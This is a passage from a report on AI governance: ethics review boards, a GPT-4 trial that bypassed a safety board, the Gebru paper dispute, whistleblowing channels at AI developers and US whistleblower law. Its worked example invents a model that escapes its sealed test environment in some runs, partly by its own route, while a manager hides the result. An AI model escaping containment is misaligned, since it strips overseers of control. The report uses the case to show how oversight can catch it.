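Stanford's researchers submit a statement of one to several pages with their grant proposal. In the first part they describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second they set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. Bernstein and colleagues added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

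A company's file should also cover the system's purpose and users, the source of its data, and the results of every test company rules require, including failed ones. A list of required tests at the front of the file, with a result or the reason for its absence beside each, would have exposed the missing test in the invented case. The team should also state what would make it stop the project, since this is easier to agree on before anyone has a launch date to defend.

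At Stanford, at least two panel members read each proposal. One knows the field and another brings a different perspective, so a medical project might go to a doctor and a philosopher. Each reader writes comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5. The chairs use the ratings, which the researchers do not see, to choose which projects the whole panel discusses. First-round comments are anonymous because the readers and the researchers are colleagues.

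Anonymity lets a junior reviewer criticise a senior colleague's project, but makes conflicts of interest harder to spot. A company could keep reviewers' names from the project team and give them to the board's chair, who checks for conflicts. Reviewers should not report to anyone responsible for the project, and their managers should reduce their other work to make time for the review.

### Decisions, appeals and checks

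The board can approve a project, approve it with conditions, delay it or refuse it. Its charter determines whether the decision binds the company, but the board should always give the team written reasons.

A good condition specifies an action, the person responsible, a deadline and the evidence that will show it is done. A condition such as "improve fairness" does not do this. In one Stanford case, researchers planning a sensor to measure stress at work promised to take privacy seriously, and the panel asked for specific design features. After further discussion, the team agreed to explain the sensor's privacy protections in every paper it published about the project. This commitment is easy to check, although it would not stop an employer from using a later version of the sensor to watch its staff.

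A board that delays a project should set an end date and list what is missing, and a board that refuses one should explain what would have to change for it to reconsider. At Stanford the panel can recommend against funding, but the funder makes the final decision. Of the researchers interviewed, 11 thought the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and 5 of them wanted it to try hard to improve the project first. Several others, mainly engineers, were wary. One feared that worries about possible harms would keep researchers away from important questions. A medical researcher asked how much authority a panel should have if it suffers no consequences when a project it approved goes wrong. A company can partly address this by recording each reader's advice and reviewing it after an incident.

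A team should be able to appeal if the board got a fact wrong, ignored evidence or broke its own procedure. Two board members who did not read the original file can hear the appeal within ten working days, while the project stays paused. A team that only disagrees with the board's judgment can instead take the matter to the company's directors.

Someone outside the team should check the evidence before marking a condition as met. Approvals should also expire. University ethics committees require researchers to report changes to a study's design, and their approvals lapse after a fixed period, such as three years. One year suits AI products better because they change faster. Stanford planned to use researchers' annual grant reports to ask whether their projects had changed.

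### What Stanford's review achieved

In its first year, the Stanford panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. The funder released no money to a project until it had completed the review. The panel asked for a further response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and three of these went through more than one round. It eventually supported all 41 proposals.

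Bernstein and colleagues analysed the problems raised in the 35 small projects. Researchers most often mentioned unrepresentative data or participants (18 projects). The panel most often raised harm to particular groups (11), followed by misuse and the failure to involve affected people in the design (8 each). In 26 of the 35 projects, the panel found at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned, but it suggested specific remedies in only 6. Some researchers complained about this, saying they wanted the panel to tell them which problems were serious and what to do about them.

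Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects replied to the survey, and 58% of respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among those the panel had asked for a further response. All respondents were willing to submit a project again, though 37% of those who had gone through a single round would do so only if they had to.

The 58% figure is weak evidence that the review changed designs. Researchers who have just received a grant may want to be polite about a review it required, and they may sincerely credit the panel with changes they would have made anyway. There was no comparison group, and the survey came after the review, so nobody knows what the researchers would have done without it. A few had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The 12 projects that did not reply may also have been less affected. If the review influenced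 58% of the 23 projects that replied and none of the others, the share of all 35 projects is about 38%.

The interviews suggest an even lower figure. Of 16 researchers, 4 could name a specific change they had made, and 2 of those described major changes. One team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six more researchers expected the review to shape their work later. Even a real change does not necessarily make a project safer. Independent experts could provide stronger evidence by comparing the plans from before and after review without knowing which was which.

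The review has continued, and by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, for AI research worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The institute published these figures in a letter urging the US National Science Foundation to adopt similar reviews, but gave no new measure of how much the review influenced project designs.

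The letter describes a case in which researchers who wanted to predict whether new chemicals were toxic realised that their tool could also help someone design a poison. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the panel for help. In response, the panel developed a framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine. The people who run the review chose this success story, but others can check what the researchers did, which they cannot do with a survey answer.

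### Lessons from research ethics committees

Medical and university ethics committees have reviewed research projects for decades. Surveys suggest that researchers generally consider the committees useful and necessary, according to Prunkl and colleagues, but critics complain of bureaucracy, inefficiency and unpredictable decisions.

Much of the delay in a review is time when nobody is reading the file. If a committee takes submissions once a month, a researcher who misses the deadline by a day has to wait another month, even if the committee needs only an hour to read the file. AI teams facing such waits will be tempted to avoid the review. A company's board should therefore accept files at any time and set deadlines for its readers. If a reader misses one, the chair should appoint a replacement. Automatic approval after a deadline would be a mistake, because an overloaded board would then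 approve the most complicated projects without reading them.

Different committees can also reach different decisions on similar research, partly because members may have no agreed rule to apply. In 2015 a computer networking conference, SIGCOMM, considered a paper on internet censorship whose authors had used thousands of people's browsers, without telling them, to test whether websites were accessible. After a long debate the organisers published the paper with a note about the ethical controversy. A board can become more consistent by keeping a file of past decisions with reasons and occasionally giving the same project to two sets of readers. Stanford gives new panel members examples of earlier reviews. In 2021 the panel's organisers had some evidence that different readers would show similar levels of concern, but had not yet tested whether readers would identify the same problems.

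University ethics committees focus on research participants, and US rules tell them not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that research produces. Researchers used to this focus often keep to it even when asked a broader question. At Stanford, 14 of the 35 statements discussed matters that the ordinary ethics committee already covered, such as participants' consent. One team wrote about protecting people from its robot during laboratory tests, when the panel wanted to know about the robot's effects on society. A company's form should use examples to show the difference between protecting participants and considering effects on society.

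*Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that some researchers have come to treat advance approval as a box-ticking exercise to get through before the real work starts, and that committees should also review research afterwards. This would suit AI companies, because a board that examines a product some months after launch can learn which of its own predictions were right.

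### What one review costs

Suppose a company wants to build an assistant that reads patients' messages to a clinic and decides which ones nurses should see first. The screening form shows that the system will affect access to medical care, so the project goes to a nine-member board. Three members read the file: a machine learning engineer, a nurse and a discrimination lawyer.

The team plans to train the assistant on old messages, treating the ones nurses answered fastest as the most urgent. The nurse suspects that patients who write poor English used to wait longer for answers. An engineer on the project spends a day and a half checking the clinic's records and finds that these patients did wait longer, so the assistant would have learned to rank their messages as less urgent.

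The board approves the project on three conditions. Clinicians must label a new set of messages by medical urgency, the team must test the assistant separately on messages in poor English, and a nurse must see every message within four hours, whatever its rank.

| Step | People | Hours | Finished by working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening form and triage | Project lead, review officer | 2 | 2 |
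| Writing the file | Three team members | 24 | 10 |
| Checking that the file is complete | Review officer | 2 | 11 |
| Independent reading | Three board members | 15 | 16 |
| Extra analysis | One engineer | 12 | 19 |
| Board meeting and preparation | Seven board members, two team members | 13 | 20 |
| Written decision | Review officer | 3 | 21 |
| Checking the conditions | One board member, review officer | 4 | 40 |
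| Check three months after launch | One board member, two team members | 6 | n/a |

The review takes 81 hours, including 43 from the project team. At $100 an hour, it costs $8,100, not counting the work needed to meet the conditions. After finishing its file, the team waits 11 working days for a decision and can do other work in the meantime. If the board had first seen the assistant a week before launch, the team would have had to relabel the data and retrain a finished system.

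The company could not treat every project like this. A hundred full reviews a year would take 8,100 hours, or the time of nearly five full-time employees. If 15 projects need a full review, 35 need an eight-hour one and 50 need only the two-hour screening, the total falls to 1,595 hours, which is less than one person's working year. Triage makes the procedure practical, but the company has to accept that the short form may miss a few risky projects.

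### GPT-4 in India

A company can also bypass a sound procedure. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review their most capable models before first release or later deployment. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed.

However, some people had used the model before the board approved it. In February 2023 a New York Times columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and declared its love for him. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India appeared to have run into the chatbot's problems months earlier. Semafor quoted Microsoft's explanation that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 "based on earlier models".

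A 2026 New Yorker investigation, summarised by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, gave a different account. Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's clearance, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, learned of it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, the episode was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

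It is unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leaders did not hear of it at the time. If that is true, OpenAI's advice against the test must have come from people lower down. It is also unclear whether someone at Microsoft decided to ignore the joint board or assumed that a limited trial did not need its approval. The rules should state that limited trials need approval, because people who use a model in a small trial face the same faults as those who use it after launch.

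A technical lock would be more reliable than a written rule. It should prevent engineers from connecting a new model to outside users until the board's secretary has entered an approval in the system. When two companies share a board, both should see the record of approvals and of any attempt to bypass them.

### Google and the language model paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside researchers about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google told her to retract it, and she and the company disagree about who bypassed the review. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her account and that of Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division.

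Dean wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper, but that the authors had shared this one only a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. A team from several departments then found that it fell below Google's standard. The team thought the authors had discussed the environmental impact of large models and the problem of bias, but had left out later research on more efficient models and recent work on reducing bias.

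Gebru wrote that she had told the company's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. In two months, she said, the policy staff had only asked for updates. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper within about a week. She was told that her manager could read her a confidential document containing the criticisms, but that she could not know who wrote it. By her account, nobody answered the detailed reply she sent.

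These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Gebru may well have announced the paper months in advance and still submitted the final draft late. Dean did not explain who had approved the paper for submission before the review was finished. Google also may not have applied its usual standard. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist quoted by ACS, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review".

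Gebru asked for the names of everyone consulted and their exact comments, and said she would leave if she didn't get them. Google treated this as a resignation, but she says the company fired her. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

It was reasonable for Google to want time to read the paper and for the authors to want to know what was wrong with it. A fair procedure would have met both needs with a fixed deadline for authors and reviewers, published criteria, written comments that the authors could answer, and an appeal to someone who had not taken part in the decision. It could have done this without revealing the reviewers' names. NDTV reported that when Google finished an internal investigation into the affair in early 2021, Dean set out a plan to clarify how the company approves papers for publication.

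## Building an internal reporting channel

A reporting channel needs fixed deadlines, written reasons for decisions and a way to appeal them. People must also be able to use it without their managers knowing.

In 2021, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 37002, which gives organisations of any size guidance on internal reporting channels. It is based on trust, impartiality and protection, and it divides the work into four steps: receiving a report, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, has published best practice principles for internal whistleblowing systems, which emphasise who can report and who is responsible for the response. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, used a more detailed checklist covering similar ground to score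 eight AI companies from 0 to 10.

### What staff may report, and who may report it

A fraud hotline takes reports about breaches of the law and of company policy. An AI developer's channel should also accept reports about breaches of its safety framework, pressure to drop or soften a safety test, misleading statements to evaluators, regulators or the public, and dangers that break no rule. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI answered that its policy covered all of these except misleading statements to outsiders, while xAI listed only breaches of the law.

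A report that a company has broken its safety framework is easy to assess only if the framework is clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined the frameworks of twelve developers and found that most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. If a company promises only to consider a pause, an employee can hardly show that it broke its framework. The channel's rules should therefore let staff report that a decision seems dangerous without naming a clause that it violates.

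Personal disputes about pay or a difficult colleague belong with human resources, unless they involve retaliation or discrimination. The reporter should need only a reasonable belief, meaning one that a person with similar expertise could hold, not proof. In its October policy, OpenAI (2024) asked staff not to conduct their own investigations. This is sensible in a fraud case, where an employee who investigates might alert the suspect, but reading logs is part of a safety tester's job. A better rule would let staff use the access they already have and ask them not to seek more.

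Transparency International wants channels to be open to anyone who learns of wrongdoing through work, including contractors and former staff. In AI, contractors test models and label data, and some employees speak up only once they have left and no longer depend on the company for a salary. The Future of Life Institute's checklist adds suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and people who help others report.

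OpenAI (2026) applies its current policy to employees, interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company, but mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union. It also tells contractors to report to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. A contractor who finds a dangerous fault in a model may not know whether it counts as an emergency, so a company would do better to let contractors use its channel directly.

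### Ways in and anonymous contact

Staff should be able to report in writing, by phone or in person, and to learn how the channel works without drawing attention to themselves. On *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), one insider at an AI company says they are "not well-informed" about the reporting procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. A former insider told AIWI that managers were automatically told which of their staff had taken the whistleblowing training. AIWI's interviews and survey do not show how common such problems are, but a company can easily avoid them by publishing its policy on a public website and training all staff.

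An anonymous channel is of limited use if investigators cannot ask the reporter questions. The usual solution is a web form on a platform run by an outside firm. The reporter describes the problem from her own device and receives a case number and password, which she uses later to log in, read the investigator's questions and reply. The platform should not record her internet address, and it should strip hidden data from her files, since a document often stores its author's name.

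Software cannot hide the identity of a reporter who describes something that only three people know. The officer who receives the report should warn her of this and agree with her on the next step. For example, if the company regularly asks project teams for their complete test records, the officer can request them without revealing that anyone has complained.

According to OpenAI (2026), its anonymous Integrity Line has been open around the clock since April 2024, and the company has no access to data that would identify an anonymous user. The 2024 policy banned staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 policy no longer includes this ban, although OpenAI may have kept it in another document. The ban was useful because a manager can often guess who made a report without technical data.

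Some people who report concerns give their names but want few others to know who they are. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's advice to employers, recommends that investigators who know a reporter's identity keep it to themselves, to prevent retaliation and avoid tainting the investigation.

### Why the legal department should not receive reports

Many companies send reports to their lawyers, who know the law and are used to keeping secrets, but who work for the company. If an engineer reports that a launch broke a safety promise, her report may later become evidence against the company, and if she is dismissed and sues, the same legal department will help defend the company against her. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* identified this conflict in OpenAI's 2024 arrangements, which ran the reporting channels through the legal team.

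Involving lawyers can also keep an investigation secret. Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from a court. The client here is the company, so the company decides whether to reveal them. Debevoise advises employers that bringing in outside lawyers may strengthen their claims to privilege over an investigation. Privilege could deprive a whistleblower of the documents she needs to show that the company knew about the danger. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that OpenAI's policy offers no assurance on this point. AIWI also quotes the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, which advises staff to avoid internal channels, particularly those run by a legal department.

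Company lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to any one manager, and a good lawyer may protect the company best by stopping a reckless launch. The lawyers should therefore advise the investigators on the law, but not decide whether to open a case, who sees it or when to close it.

### Other possible recipients

Compliance staff check whether a company follows the law and its own rules. They work full-time, know whom to ask and can open a case the same day. However, in many companies the head of compliance reports to the top lawyer, which brings back the conflict of interest. ISO 37002 recommends that the people who run the channel have direct access to the organisation's governing body. For a company, this means the directors should appoint the head of the channel, set the channel's budget and approve any decision to dismiss its head.

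A committee of directors has more power and, if its members are not executives, more independence. But directors work part-time, and few can judge whether a sealed test environment was badly built. They are better suited to supervising the channel and handling reports about senior leaders than to reading every message.

A traditional ombudsperson is a neutral adviser who listens in confidence, explains the options and may mediate. This helps an employee who is unsure whether her worry is worth reporting. But the ombudsperson does not conduct formal investigations, and telling one about a danger may not count as telling the company. The Future of Life Institute uses the word instead for a reporting line run by an outside provider.

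An outside firm can run the web form for reports, investigate the reports, or do both. Staff may trust it more than an internal team, and its investigators have no careers to protect inside the company. But the firm depends on the company for future work, and a firm that only runs the web form usually forwards reports to someone inside. Before relying on an outside hotline, an employee should find out who reads the messages.

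A large developer can combine these options. An outside platform receives reports, and a compliance officer who answers to a board committee manages the cases. The officer calls on technical reviewers for safety questions and an outside investigator for serious misconduct. A small company without a compliance department can split the work between one non-executive director and an outside firm.

Reports about senior leaders need a separate route. The reporter should be able to tick a box on the form that sends her report straight to the chair of the directors' committee, bypassing anyone who works for the executive she names. If she names a committee member, the report should go to a different director and an outside investigator. The platform should apply these rules automatically, because receiving a complaint about the chief executive puts a compliance officer in a difficult position, even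 if the officer forwards it at once.

### What AI safety concerns need beyond a hotline

Investigators who can trace financial fraud may not be able to interpret a model's test logs. Debevoise advises companies to make sure that investigators have AI expertise or access to consultants. Investigators also need to be independent of the project. They should not have worked on it, and they should not report to anyone responsible for its launch or stand to earn a bonus from it. In a small company, everyone who understands the system may have helped to build it, so the company should keep two or three outside experts under contract, with confidentiality agreements already signed. Negotiating these terms after a report arrives can take weeks.

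In the 2025 survey, OpenAI answered that those running its channel could consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards and hire outside experts without approval. The 2026 policy mentions only "relevant subject matter experts", and AIWI could not tell whether these are internal or external.

Sometimes the reporter and the project team will agree on the facts but not on how dangerous they are. The reviewers can still establish whether the team ran the required tests and whether the people who made the decision saw the results. They can also ask each side what evidence would change its mind, and run an extra test if one would help. If the disagreement remains, the reviewers should put both views in writing, and the people responsible for the decision should record why they chose one. The channel should not normally overrule a decision that the right people made with full information,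 since that would let any determined employee replace the company's judgment with her own.

OpenAI applies a similar standard when it reviews safety concerns. Its reviewers can take the matter to senior leaders, to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group or to the directors' Safety and Security Committee. They can also close the matter if they conclude that the decision was made "with appropriate stakeholder involvement". This is reasonable when the reporter simply disagrees with the outcome, but inadequate when she believes that the people involved hid evidence or had a strong interest in launching.

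Debevoise suggests explaining to whistleblowers the drawbacks and risks of the alternatives they propose, since they may lack the wider context. An engineer who learns that a delay would leave users with an older and more dangerous model may well change her mind. But the explanation should come after the review, because a company that starts with its reasons for going ahead may sound as if it has already decided.

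Speed matters more for reports about AI than in most fraud cases. In its checklist, the Future of Life Institute asks companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A company with a release ten days away could meet both deadlines and still launch long before anyone had examined the problem. Some releases also cannot be undone, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy.

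The reporting form should ask whether something irreversible will happen within the next two weeks. If so, an officer should read the report within 24 hours, including at weekends, and be able to ask for a short hold on the release. The officer needs to judge only whether the claim is specific and serious enough that a delay would do less harm than wrongly dismissing it. The hold could lapse after 72 hours unless the chair of the review board extends it, so that a malicious or careless report can't block a launch for long.

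### Deadlines, feedback and appeals

For ordinary cases, a good timetable is an acknowledgement within two working days, an update within 30 days and every month after that, and a result within 90 days. If the investigation takes longer, the officer should explain why and give a new date. Debevoise, which advises employers, recommends avoiding delays because frustrated whistleblowers are more likely to take their complaints outside the organisation.

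The final message to the reporter should describe what the investigators examined, what they found and what the company will change. It can leave out a colleague's punishment, which is usually confidential. If the company says only that it has "addressed" the matter, the reporter cannot tell whether anyone understood it.

A reporter should be able to appeal if the investigators overlooked evidence, had a conflict of interest or didn't follow the procedure. Someone who took no part in the case, such as a member of the directors' committee, should decide the appeal within ten working days. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave all eight companies it assessed zero for both appeals and acknowledging reports within seven days.

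Companies that scored these zeros may still do these things. Google DeepMind appears to have told the institute, in its survey response, that its policy promised an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, with a right to escalate if the company missed a deadline. The institute still gave it 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback. Outsiders cannot resolve the discrepancy without seeing the policy.

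### OpenAI's policy in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a scandal over non-disparagement agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company. The policy was three pages long. The January 2026 version has thirteen pages, including appendices for particular countries.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who coordinates | Unnamed "dedicated functions"; the legal team answers questions and receives emailed concerns | The compliance team |
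| Breach of AI safety policy | Misconduct | Misconduct if intentional |
| Other safety worries | Go to the team responsible for the subject | Compliance reviews them with experts |
| Acknowledgement | No deadline | Two business days for misconduct; no deadline for safety concerns |
| Update | At the company's discretion | 30 days for misconduct; notice when a safety review ends |
| Later check on the reporter | None | Possible 30–45 days after some misconduct cases |
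| Reports about senior leaders | No separate route | No separate route |
| Appeal | None | None |

The biggest improvement is in how safety concerns are handled. Under the old policy, if an employee objected to a launch without alleging misconduct, her concern could go to the team in charge of that launch. She can now take it to compliance staff, who can pass it on to the directors' safety committee.

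The new deadlines, however, appear only in the section on misconduct. OpenAI promises to notify people who raise safety concerns once the review has ended, but does not say how long the review will take. Safety concerns, which are the most likely to be urgent, therefore have the weakest guarantee. The policy also lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", OpenAI's safety framework, as an example of a safety concern, but treats an intentional violation of safety policy as misconduct. Someone who reports a breach of the framework often cannot know whether it was intentional, and therefore whether the deadlines apply.

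In a misconduct case at OpenAI, the investigator discusses the findings with departments such as human resources and then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest when it assigns a case, but its policy does not specify who replaces a manager who is close to the person under investigation. The company may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations, but a reporter cannot require it to.

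AIWI assessed the 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles and European Union law, and sent OpenAI its recommendations. Its reviewers included Wim Vandekerckhove, a business ethics professor who convened the group that developed ISO 37002. In January 2026, after a preliminary review, AIWI reported that the new policy at least partly met 8 of the 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so the changes may not be a response to them.

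AIWI could not tell how independent OpenAI's compliance team is from lawyers, human resources and executives. It found no way for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome to appeal or go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. It also found nothing that makes the promise of protection legally binding beyond what the law already requires. OpenAI's promise to ask for a reporter's consent before sharing her identity appears only in the appendix for the European Union.

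The count of 8 out of 13 is less impressive than it sounds. AIWI counted the stronger compliance team as partial progress on the legal department's conflict of interest, even though it called the team's independence ambiguous. The assessment is also preliminary and based on the policy's text, so OpenAI's practice may be better or worse than its written policy.

AIWI also campaigns for companies to publish their policies and helps whistleblowers find lawyers and money. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by one of AIWI's leaders, presented OpenAI's latest dismissals as evidence of the dangers of self-policing. These aims give AIWI a reason to look hard for faults, but also a reason to praise a company that publishes its policy, to encourage others to do the same. Readers can check the main gaps, such as the lack of an appeal, in the policy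 itself.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. OpenAI describes its framework as a way to track, investigate and disclose worrying model behaviour. Such a process could ensure that a model's escape from a test is recorded. It is less suited to a complaint that a manager removed the escape from a report, because that complaint is about a person's conduct and belongs in the ordinary channel.

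### What other developers have published

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). It published part of one in December. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the document covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Policies that Anthropic had not published cover other misconduct. Staff report anonymously through a platform run by NAVEX, an outside provider. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two further routes: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

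Anonymous reports about the framework go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, when the policy came out. He could understand a technical report and act on it quickly. But the officer is also responsible for carrying out the framework, so a complaint that the company broke it may be a complaint about his own work. Reports openly about him go to Anthropic's president, another executive. A directors' committee would be more independent in both cases. However, Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews, and AIWI knew of no other frontier developer that had publicly made such a promise.

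Google publishes its code of conduct and said in the 2025 survey that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. In January 2026, AIWI still counted Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published their whistleblowing policies. Google nevertheless had the highest average in the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 assessment, with 4.9 out of 10, against 4.8 for OpenAI and 4.7 for Anthropic. Differences this small mean little, and the institute relied partly on companies' own descriptions of documents that outsiders could not read.

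Meta averaged 2.2 in the same assessment. It scored well for offering several channels, including one run by an outside provider, but got zero for every item specific to AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later judged the quality of Meta's policy reasonable in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), but considered that the company had undermined the policy through its conduct, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

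xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees". This explains why the company has not needed to publish it but gives no reason to keep it secret. In the survey of November 2025, xAI answered that it had no deadlines for handling reports and specified no technical measures to protect anonymous reporters. Its average score was 1.0.

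These assessments did not cover Microsoft, which publishes a company-wide code of conduct and lets staff report breaches anonymously through its Integrity Portal. A general channel like this may work well for AI, provided that someone with technical knowledge reads the reports about models. Stelling and colleagues did assess Microsoft's safety framework, and found that it mentioned a role close to that of an executive risk officer but did not describe it in detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks in their study earned no credit for involving internal auditors, who would otherwise be well placed to support a reporting channel.

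In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign with more than 35 signatories, including former employees of AI companies, legal experts and academics. It asks companies to publish information about their reporting channels in two stages. At Level 1, they publish the whole policy, including who receives reports, how investigations work and what rights staff have. At Level 2, they also publish evidence of how well the channel works, such as the number of reports and how satisfied reporters are. OpenAI was the first to reach Level 1, and no developer had reached Level 2 by December 2025.

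AIWI argues that a reporting policy contains no trade secrets and that companies in other industries, such as the brewer Heineken and the chip equipment maker ASML, already publish theirs. It accepts that a good policy does not guarantee a good channel. In a Dutch study that AIWI cites, 54% of 70 companies published statistics about their cases, so Level 2 is not an unrealistic demand. A company with few cases could publish combined totals for several years, since a figure of one report about one team could identify the reporter.

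Publishing the policy is worthwhile even if the policy is mediocre. Staff can read it at home without leaving a record, job applicants can compare employers, and outsiders can point out mistakes. AIWI could list the gaps in OpenAI's policy only because OpenAI had published it.

### The omitted test, day by day

In the invented case, the release report omitted a test in which the model escaped in 9 of 40 runs. The launch manager refused to tell the review board, which had already approved the release. Suppose the company has built its channel as described above, and the release is due on day 10.

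**Day 0, Monday.** The tester fills in the web form at home. She gives the location of the logs but does not copy them to her laptop, because that might break the company's security rules. She ticks the box for a release within two weeks and writes down her case number and password.

On day 1, the compliance officer reads the report at 8 a.m. and acknowledges it. She checks that nobody who will handle the case works for the launch manager, and has the security team preserve the logs and every draft of the report. Only three people ran the test, so she warns the tester that colleagues may guess who complained. To make that less likely, they agree that she will ask for the records of all twelve required tests, as she does in her regular spot checks.

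The records arrive after lunch. The logs list twelve tests, but the release report lists only eleven. The officer informs the chair of the review board, without mentioning the tester, and the chair suspends the approval until the board can meet.

On day 2, the officer opens two cases that can proceed independently. In the first, two technical reviewers, one from an unrelated team and one from outside the company, will examine the model. In the second, an outside investigator will find out who removed the result and why.

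**Days 3 and 4.** The reviewers find that somebody left a network connection open in the test environment. The model used it in six of the nine escapes, so the report's author was partly right that the test was badly set up. In the other three, the model got out by a different route. The reviewers cannot tell which settings the team used, so the officer asks the tester through her anonymous mailbox. She replies that evening with the name of the file.

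**Day 7, the following Monday.** The reviewers close the connection and repeat the test. The model escapes in 2 of 40 runs.

The board meets on day 8. An engineer from the project argues that customers will use the model in a more restricted environment, where the remaining route does not exist. One reviewer agrees with him, but the other thinks customers will loosen the restrictions. The board reads both opinions and withholds approval until the team has repaired the fault and the model has completed 300 runs without an escape.

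The requirement is 300 runs because 40 would prove too little. A model that escapes in 7% of runs still has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 40 runs without escaping. With 300 runs, a model that escapes only 1% of the time has about the same chance. Neither test can show that a model will never escape, but the longer one can rule out much lower escape rates.

**Day 10.** The planned release date passes. The launch manager tells his team that the board has asked for more testing, which is true and reveals nothing about the report.

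On day 23, the repaired model completes its 300 runs without an escape, and the board approves it. The company releases it two days later, 15 days behind schedule. The officer tells the tester that the safety case is closed, explains the board's reasons and reminds her that the misconduct case is still open.

**Day 30.** The tester receives an update on the misconduct case. The investigator has read the drafts and still has two people to interview.

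On day 41, the investigator concludes that the report's author removed the result on the launch manager's instructions. Both believed the test was meaningless, but the framework left that decision to the board. The investigator finds no intention to deceive. The company changes its release form so that it lists every required test automatically and nobody can delete a line. The tester receives a summary the next day.

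**On day 50**, she appeals. The investigator missed a message in which the launch manager wrote that the board would "only panic" if it saw the result. A director who has not dealt with the case reads the message and asks the manager to explain it.

**On day 62**, the director changes the finding to a deliberate omission and passes the case to an executive outside the manager's department, who will decide the consequences. The officer tells the tester that her appeal has succeeded, but not what will happen to the manager.

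On day 63, the officer closes the case. She leaves the anonymous mailbox open for another year and makes a note to ask the tester every three months whether anyone has treated her differently.

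## What the law protects and what it requires of employers

The company in the invented case investigated the tester's report and did not punish her for it, so she never needed a lawyer. If it had dismissed her on day 1, her legal position would have depended on where she worked, whom she had told and whether the missing test broke any law. Whistleblower laws mostly forbid retaliation. Some also require employers to run a reporting channel, but few require anyone to act on a warning.

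### Federal law in the United States

The US has no general federal statute protecting private-sector whistleblowers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide by a legal think tank, describes a patchwork of laws for particular industries and subjects. These laws protect railway workers who report safety violations, for example, and give food workers similar protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act gives federal employees broader protection, covering warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a rule. A government scientist who warns that a model might escape from its test environment may therefore have protection that a company tester with the same evidence lacks.

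Laws written for finance protect some AI employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids publicly traded companies and some of their subsidiaries from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. Employees are protected even if they report only to a supervisor. The National Law Review adds that they can take a retaliation case to a jury even if they have signed an agreement meant to prevent it. The Act covers Google, Microsoft and Meta, but usually not privately held developers.

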